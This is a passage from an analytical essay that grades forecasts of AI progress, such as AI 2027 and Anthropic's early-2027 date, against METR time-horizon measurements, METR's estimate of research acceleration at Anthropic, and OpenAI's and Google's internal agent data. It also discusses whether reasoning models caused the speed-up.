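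In February 2026, METR's results therefore put AI well behind the scenario when compared with the graph, but slightly ahead when compared with the model. Both comparisons are legitimate. The public saw the graph, so that shortfall counts against the forecast as communicated. The corrected trajectory is a better test of the authors' assumptions about growth, although they identified it only after some of the results were in.

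The model's inputs, published in April 2025, avoid that problem. If the 80% horizon was 15 minutes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and doubled every 4.5 months, it would have reached about two hours by April 2026. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would have reached about two and a half hours. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given less than an hour. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes that month, so Lifland and Jurkovic's growth rate was much closer than the long-run trend on the 80% horizon, but still slightly too slow.

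This success is little evidence of whether doublings are shrinking, because the two versions differ by only half an hour after 13 months. The gap is wider by December 2026, with one version at about 17 hours and the other at less than seven.

### Scoring the whole scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's other numerical predictions for 2025. Overall, they found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had more data and put the figure at about 75%.

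The overall grade was lower than the grade for time horizons because several other measures lagged. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The speedup of AI research was also behind, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

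The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors considered that method a worse indicator.

Even a well-made scenario of this kind would probably predict events too early. An author may choose the most likely timing for each step, but a step can be much slower than expected and only a little faster, because it can't take less than zero time. Delays therefore tend to outweigh gains, and one should expect a scenario faster than its authors' medians to get a grade somewhat below 100%.

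At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they put the rise between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors have revised their dates several times and changed the milestone. Their new model estimates the date of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. Their latest forecast is for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

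| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

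The first revisions moved the dates later, after the feedback on the model and the discovery of the bug. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. METR had released TH1.1, which showed a faster trend, and newly measured models had continued it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

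At a constant doubling time, going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes to three working years takes about 12 doublings, or 68 months at Kokotajlo's old rate. Shortening the doubling time to four months saves about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year then saves another six. METR's data therefore accounted for most of the change, and Kokotajlo's impression of one model had a smaller effect. With both changes, the horizon would reach one year in autumn 2029, more than a year after his median of mid-2028, so his forecast also depended on growth accelerating.

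By August the group had lost some confidence in horizons as a guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that no one knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and their answers give very different dates. Both problems are among the weak points in the April 2025 model.

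The group added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It preferred uplift because it was less uncertain about the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

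But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x was a judgment call between these figures. The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

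Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved earlier by about two years. His 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These ranges are so wide that few arrival dates would prove either forecast wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

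Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR made the comparison using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

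According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's grounds were that the evidence could help other developers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In the published evidence, the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understate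 how good its models were, in which case the higher estimate overstates the speedup, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

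A doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainty. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough estimate of the current speedup in researchers' work is 10x.

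Anthropic staff informally reported about 12x, but self-reports like these may be too high. In July, Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that, if the code was of the same quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

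The AI Futures Project published its response within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided no one deliberately slowed development by much.

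Their simple extrapolations used measures such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, and gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. None of the simple methods used time horizons. The forecast therefore returns to the scenario's dates without confirming its horizon curve, and METR's next horizon measurements won't show whether the forecast is right.

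The METR report influenced the new forecast more than any other source, so the forecast shares its weaknesses. If the 1.4 estimate is more accurate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra growth, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.3x rather than 1.7x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, so a low estimate would not be very surprising.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

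### Anthropic's early-2027 date

Anthropic forecast an even earlier date than the AI Futures Project. In a blog post about its March 2025 policy recommendations to the US government, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It expected these systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and to be able to work alone for days or weeks. In the recommendations themselves, the company wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held to roughly the early-2027 date.

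Anthropic gave few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt derived some in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. Greenblatt assumed that powerful AI arrives in March 2027 and worked backwards, compressing the remaining part of the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its length. Anthropic never endorsed the resulting milestones.

The milestones concern engineering tasks inside an AI company, which are harder than METR's tasks. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the horizon on these internal tasks, so each milestone requires a METR horizon twice as long as the one it states. The table treats "many months" as at least three months.

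| Due | Tasks AI completes more often than not | METR horizon required | Best measured horizon | Speedup of engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 16h | 12h in February; at least 16h in April | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | 160h | At least 16h, interval up to 55h | Almost 3x |
| September 2026 | Many months | 1,000h or more | About 40h on TH2 | About 5x |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – | – | – |

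AI roughly met the March milestone. Claude Mythos Preview reached the required horizon in April, and Anthropic would have had the model internally before releasing it. AI almost certainly missed the June milestone, since even the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview was only about a third of the required horizon. By September the gap was larger, since a horizon of 40 hours is more than four doublings short of 1,000, even if hours on TH2 are equivalent to hours on the older suites. If the much larger discount in Naam's company data is right, AI missed all three milestones.

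The speedup milestones fared better. Kwa's estimate of more than 2x for spring 2026 is compatible with the June milestone of "almost 3x" but doesn't confirm it. Cotra's estimate of about 10x for the autumn is twice the September milestone. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and Lifland and colleagues now attribute the same acceleration to AI. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt helped with Cotra's modelling and both calculations start from METR's estimate. But it suggests that AI can greatly speed up a company's research while still failing at most tasks that take months.

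Under the timeline, by October or November 2026 AI would also usually complete huge, easily checked software projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in C. Redwood Research reported in the spring that AI could already often do projects on that scale. The December milestone, due this month, looks unlikely. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's research comes close to full automation only at the end of 2027.

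Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because METR's trend pointed to much slower progress. On that trend, AI would reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both in April, eight months early. Greenblatt was right that the early-2027 timeline required too much growth in horizons, but the trend behind that argument was too slow.

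Anthropic's forecast has not yet resolved. Greenblatt would count it as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

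## The objection that software horizons do not resolve forecasts about general ability

Sceptics argue that a software time horizon can't make a forecast of "one-day AI" true, because the forecast is about a day of work in general. They say METR's suites consist almost entirely of self-contained software tasks that a computer can score, and that success on such tasks is a poor guide to how an AI would do on other work.

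The sceptics' objection applies only to forecasts about general ability. Ngo and Kokotajlo wrote about most, or nearly all, intellectual tasks, and Schrittwieser wrote about working autonomously for a full day. The objection doesn't apply to METR's one-month forecast, which was limited to software, or to Cotra's forecast, which named METR's own task suite.

The description of the suites is accurate. The newsletter Understanding AI calls METR's tasks well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, unlike much human work. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The suites probably also make AI look more capable than it is, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on.

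Whether software results carry over to other work is harder to settle, because horizons there could differ in length, in growth rate, or in both. If they are shorter but double just as fast, the forecasts will come true a few years late. If they also grow more slowly, the delay will keep getting longer.

### Horizons on other benchmarks

The first broad evidence came in July 2025 from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. METR used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of curve as in its original paper, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to find both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average steepness from its own tasks. On METR's own tasks,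 this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

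A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the lag in computer use. The interface may explain part of this lag, since the OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the web page instead of a screenshot.

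For computer use, the evidence in 2025 pointed to a delay. Self-driving seems closer to what the sceptics expect. A tenfold rise takes five and a half years if the doubling time is 20 months, compared with just over one year if it is four months.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample makes this weaker evidence about general ability. Computer use was the only field with short horizons, so METR couldn't say whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate. People may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave the slowest fields out of the data. The benchmarks hardly cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

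### Office work, rated by people who do it

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to sampling work in general. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote two realistic examples of each. Five models from a pool of more than 40 answered each example. People with experience of the job then said how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

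By that standard, the best models had a 50% horizon of three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024 and one week in the third quarter of 2025, a doubling time of 3.8 months. On METR's software tasks, the best model of August 2025, GPT-5, had a horizon of two to three and a half hours. Taken at face value, these results mean that AI was further ahead in written office work than in software, the opposite of what the sceptics claim.

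The comparison is misleading, however, because task length had so little effect in the labour-market ratings. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the ratings the factor is only about 1.1, and in roughly three quarters of job families the effect of length was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In its July 2025 study, METR left out benchmarks where the factor was below 1.28 for most models, because it considered a horizon meaningless there, and the same rule would have excluded the ratings.

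Because the curve is so flat, a small gain in success rate produces a large gain in the 50% horizon. Making a task ten times longer lowers the predicted success rate only from 60% to about 52%, so a gain of about eight percentage points lengthens the 50% horizon tenfold. Models gained 8 to 11 points a year, enough to double the horizon every three or four months. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the failure rate halves only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. Both figures describe the same progress, but the slower one is more useful to an employer deciding whether to hand over a task.

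The result also depends heavily on how good an answer has to be. The curve fitted to all models crosses 50% at about 55 hours for minimally sufficient answers, but at about two hours for answers of average quality. For superior answers, it is below 50% even on one-minute tasks. These models include small and old ones, so today's best would do better. Still, Ngo's definition requires a system to outperform most experts, which is much closer to "superior" than to "minimally sufficient".

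Length also hardly affected difficulty in some of the other benchmarks METR looked at. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate significantly with o1's success. METR had expected a correlation because the skills seem close to those in its own suite. Where longer jobs are not harder for AI, "one-hour AI" and "one-day AI" are not successive stages, so there is nothing to measure when forecasting a date for each. This problem is more basic than a short horizon, and faster progress would not remove it.

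### Tasks that need judgment

Workers in the MIT study rated written answers to clearly stated tasks. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks with less definite goals, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models fell short on both.

Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Clearing the bar presumably doesn't make an evaluation useful to METR, since its staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful. These grades can't be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The sceptics are therefore right that AI is weaker at this work than at software, but nobody has shown that it is improving more slowly.

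### How agents do on OpenAI's and Google's own research

AI companies can avoid the artificiality of benchmarks by recording what happens when their own staff give work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, did this for research inside the company. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, according to its estimates, and estimated how often agents finished them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

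| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task type, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a trained model to users. So no single horizon describes what agents can do, even within one company's technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

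The two groups allow a rough estimate of the horizon. If the typical task in each group lies at the geometric middle of its range, a logistic curve through both points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023. The curve is also about as steep as METR's.

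The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is weaker because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks OpenAI reported on. But it suggests that agents became much better at attempting long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

The mix of tasks and the way OpenAI counts success could both distort these figures. Researchers choose what to give an agent, and they probably choose harder tasks as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. An agent that does most of a task but needs one correction may save a lot of time, but it hasn't finished the task alone.

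Google's safety report on its own model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is the other source of internal data. Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly. METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic.

### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI published its figures, Naam used them, along with Google's, to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compared 80% horizons, estimating METR's from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

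The division is correct: 26.7 hours is 1,602 minutes, which makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure is also close to the estimate of 13 to 16 minutes from the two groups of tasks above. Naam's low numbers for internal work therefore look about right, at least for OpenAI. The number they are compared with is more doubtful.

Naam's critics replied that the capability index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. METR's measurements support this objection. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the 80% horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in April. On TH1.1, the 50% horizon doubled every 19 weeks for models since 2023, or every 13 weeks for models since 2024. At the 19-week pace, the 80% horizon would have been just under seven hours on 1 September, about 34 times OpenAI's internal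 figure rather than 133 times.

They also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead, in which case a horizon for the best model anywhere shouldn't be compared with what happens at OpenAI or Google. When Naam used the index scores of the companies' own models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so the choice of model accounts for a factor of about four, and most of the gap remains.

No one can check directly whether Anthropic's agents do better on internal work, because the company has not published comparable data. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic's models struggle with real work too. In Hong's tests, its Claude Fable 5.2 was among the models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

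A further reply was that some research tasks may be impossible for anyone, for example because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. METR's tasks seldom have this problem, because a person has completed most of them. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks can't be done, whatever their length, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a curve as steep as METR's, that would cut the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon by only a third. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks, or how often OpenAI's researchers finish research tasks unaided in the estimated time. Ngo's standard would require the second figure, because it compares AI with experts and doesn't demand a fixed success rate.

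Much of the gap could also come from whose hours are being counted. METR's hours are those of a newcomer to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who know its code well. If newcomers at OpenAI took 5 to 18 times as long, as contractors did on METR's own code, 12 minutes of a researcher's time would be one to three and a half hours of a newcomer's. The upper end of that range is longer than any 80% horizon METR has measured. This would reconcile the two sets of numbers, but it wouldn't make AI any more useful to OpenAI. The internal figure is the better guide for a company that wants to replace a day of its engineers' work, because the AI would have to do what those engineers do in a day.

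Naam also argues that the gap is growing. At 80% success this is probably right, given how slowly OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October. At 50%, the five-month doubling time from March to October is close to METR's trend since 2023, but slower than the 3.6 months or so in the latest reports from TH2, so the gap may be growing there too.

Naam puts the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario at 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's, which is strong evidence against the scenario as a description of everyday research. But the size of the gap should not have surprised at least one of the forecasters Naam criticizes. In April 2025, Lifland had already allowed for a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real work, while Naam's matched ratios are 33 and 41. Greenblatt's factor of two for engineering tasks inside an AI company was far too small by comparison. At 50% success,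 the 40-hour horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on TH2 is about 18 times the rough October estimate for OpenAI's internal work.

### Which verdicts change with the measure

OpenAI's tasks are still technical work in one industry, so they can't settle a forecast about work in general. But they show how much a verdict can change even within AI research. The table uses rough horizons calculated from OpenAI's figures.

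| Forecast | On METR's software tasks | On OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo: one-hour AGI around 2025 | Reached in early 2025 at 50%, and in February 2026 at 80% | Reached in spring 2026 at 50%; not reached at 80% |
| Kokotajlo: nearly all 33-minute tasks in 2026 | Passed at 50% and 80% | Passed at 50%; not reached at 80% |
| Schrittwieser: a full working day by mid-2026 | True at 50%; false at 80% | False at both |
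| AI 2027: the 80% horizon curve | Close to the corrected curve in early 2026 | Far behind |
| Todd: half of tasks lasting several weeks by late 2028 | Ahead of schedule | Uncertain |

The choice of tasks most clearly changes the verdict on Schrittwieser's forecast. Someone could use the data to call it early, correct or wrong. Eight months after Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's tasks, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. On the MIT ratings, models had passed a working day well before he made the forecast, if minimally sufficient answers count.

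Ngo's one-hour claim was about a year late on the internal data at 50% success, and would be later still on the visual computer tasks of 2025. His ten-minute claim failed under any measure of average performance, because one counterexample was enough to refute it. The outcome of Kokotajlo's entry for 2026 depends on the reliability required. "Pretty much all" tasks surely requires at least 80%, so the internal data count against it.

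Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 and METR's one-month forecast don't change, because both specified METR's kind of task. If METR had meant OpenAI's internal work, its forecast dates would look more accurate than they do now. Going from 2 hours 15 minutes to a working month takes 6.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in May 2029, within METR's range of late 2028 to early 2031.

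Todd's forecast for late 2028 is the most borderline. At the same pace, doubling every five months, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon would reach about 70 hours by November 2028, a little under two working weeks. That is short of Todd's "several weeks", but doubling every four months would bring it to about 170 hours, or just over four working weeks.

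## Whether reasoning models vindicated or overshot the forecasts

Software horizons have grown faster since early 2025 than most forecasters expected. The doubling time fell by between a third and a half. People often credit reasoning models, which developers began releasing in late 2024, though the faster growth may have started before the first of them. The growth matches the forecasts of only some of the people who expected rapid progress, though some conclude from it that the forecasters with the earliest dates were right.

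### How far the doubling time fell

In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt noted that the 2025 figure could come from a single jump when o3 was released, followed by growth close to the historical average. METR's numbers at the time fitted that reading. On TH1.0, the horizon doubled every 110 days between o1 and o3, and every 208 days between o3 and GPT-5.

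Two later results count against a single jump. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November with a TH1.0 horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a doubling every 101 days since GPT-5. TH1.1 then changed the estimates for the older models, which made the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 137 days.

The new suite also moved the apparent start of the speed-up from 2025 to 2024. On the old suite, TH1.0, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 9 minutes and o1 reached 41 minutes 13 months later, a doubling every 180 days, which is almost the same as Greenblatt's figure for 2024. On the new suite, TH1.1, the same two models have horizons of about 4 and 38 minutes, a doubling every four months.

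Two analyses from outside METR also give doubling times well below seven months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refits the TH1.1 results with a different statistical model and gets 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling about every five months. A language model estimated the task lengths in that benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about the length of any horizon than about the trend.

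| Measure | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 and TH1.1 joined | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| TH1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| TH1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Moss, on TH1.1 | Up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Press reports on TH2 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

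The table gives a rough estimate of how much of the speed-up comes from the change of suite. For models since 2023, growth was 19% faster than the long-run rate on TH1.0 and 50% faster on TH1.1, so more than half of the apparent speed-up appeared only with the new tasks. For models since 2024, growth was 80% faster on TH1.0 and 120% faster on TH1.1, so two thirds of the speed-up was already present on the old suite.

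Errors in the human task times matter less. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, they could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change to the 131-day doubling time gives 118 to 144 days, still far below 196.

Growth was even faster than METR measured if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. The March 2026 correction implies slower growth, because METR found that it lowered recent models' horizons more than those of earlier models. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest effect METR reported, would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-4 by about 5%.

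The evidence at 80% success was less clear for a while. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. The data supported this until February 2026. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon rose from 24 to 70 minutes, doubling every 6.3 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 3.8 months.

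Some of that difference may come from the method. Because METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short ones. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 3 hours 6 minutes in April, which shortened the doubling time since o3 to four months at 80% success too. One model accounts for that change, so the speed-up is less certain at 80% than at 50%.

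### Whether reasoning models were the cause

Some evidence suggests that progress sped up before the first reasoning model was released, in which case reasoning models can't have caused the speed-up. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, the Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising about twice as fast early that year. Moss found a kink in METR's data when the data included models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model released in June 2024. But Moss also thought that, by eye, two straight lines meeting around the time of o1 fitted METR's original chart better than one.

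A single curve fits WeirdML's results well from June 2023 to February 2026, which also counts against a sudden change in late 2024. It should fit poorly if reasoning models had abruptly doubled the growth rate. The series starts too late to show whether growth was slower before 2023.

The early start of the speed-up on METR's suite was partly a recovery from a stall. On TH1.1, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, hardly longer than GPT-4's a year earlier. Nine months later, o1 reached 38 minutes. A trend line that starts in early 2024 therefore makes the underlying growth look faster than it was. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled every 6.1 months, close to the long-run rate. From o1 to Claude Mythos Preview, it doubled every 3.4 months if Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, or every 4.3 months if it was at the bottom of its interval. Most of the lasting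 speed-up on METR's tasks therefore came after the first reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning is the best explanation for that later growth. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, lets it try many times, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America reports that this training drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Most of METR's tasks are also easy to check automatically, so the benefit should be especially clear on them.

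The measurements might overstate the speed-up. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving, and METR had published descriptions of its tasks. A developer could have trained on similar problems, deliberately or not. But most recent models did about as well on METR's private tasks as on the full suite, so direct training on public tasks can't explain much of the speed-up. Developers may also have concentrated on software in general, which is harder to rule out. If they did, the speed-up would be real but limited to software.

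Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer. *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that this was the main cause of recent gains, though Greenblatt has disputed this. If Ord is right, growth should soon return to its earlier rate, because developers can't keep multiplying the cost of every answer.

Larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning, are a weaker explanation. By August 2025 several companies had trained models with much more computing power than GPT-4, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps from this. Greenblatt also thought GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model, which suggests OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. The claim about GPT-5 was an outsider's inference about one company's model, and it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

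Growth in total computing power can't easily account for the speed-up either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of horizon growth, with a range of 31 to 71%, and more computing power the rest. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 131 days makes growth 50% faster, and computing power's contribution would have to nearly double to explain all of that. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute had been growing three- to fourfold a year. It would have had to grow roughly 8- to 14-fold a year instead. If computing power's contribution stayed the same, the contribution of better algorithms must have about doubled, which would be consistent with the introduction of new training methods.

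AI's help with AI research came too late to have started the speed-up in horizon growth. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, a baseline that covers most of the period in which horizon growth had already sped up. AI may still have helped keep growth fast during 2026.

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models was probably the main cause of fast growth on METR's tasks from 2025. It was probably not the only cause of the change in 2024, part of which came from METR's choice of tasks.

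### Whether an easy stretch created the break

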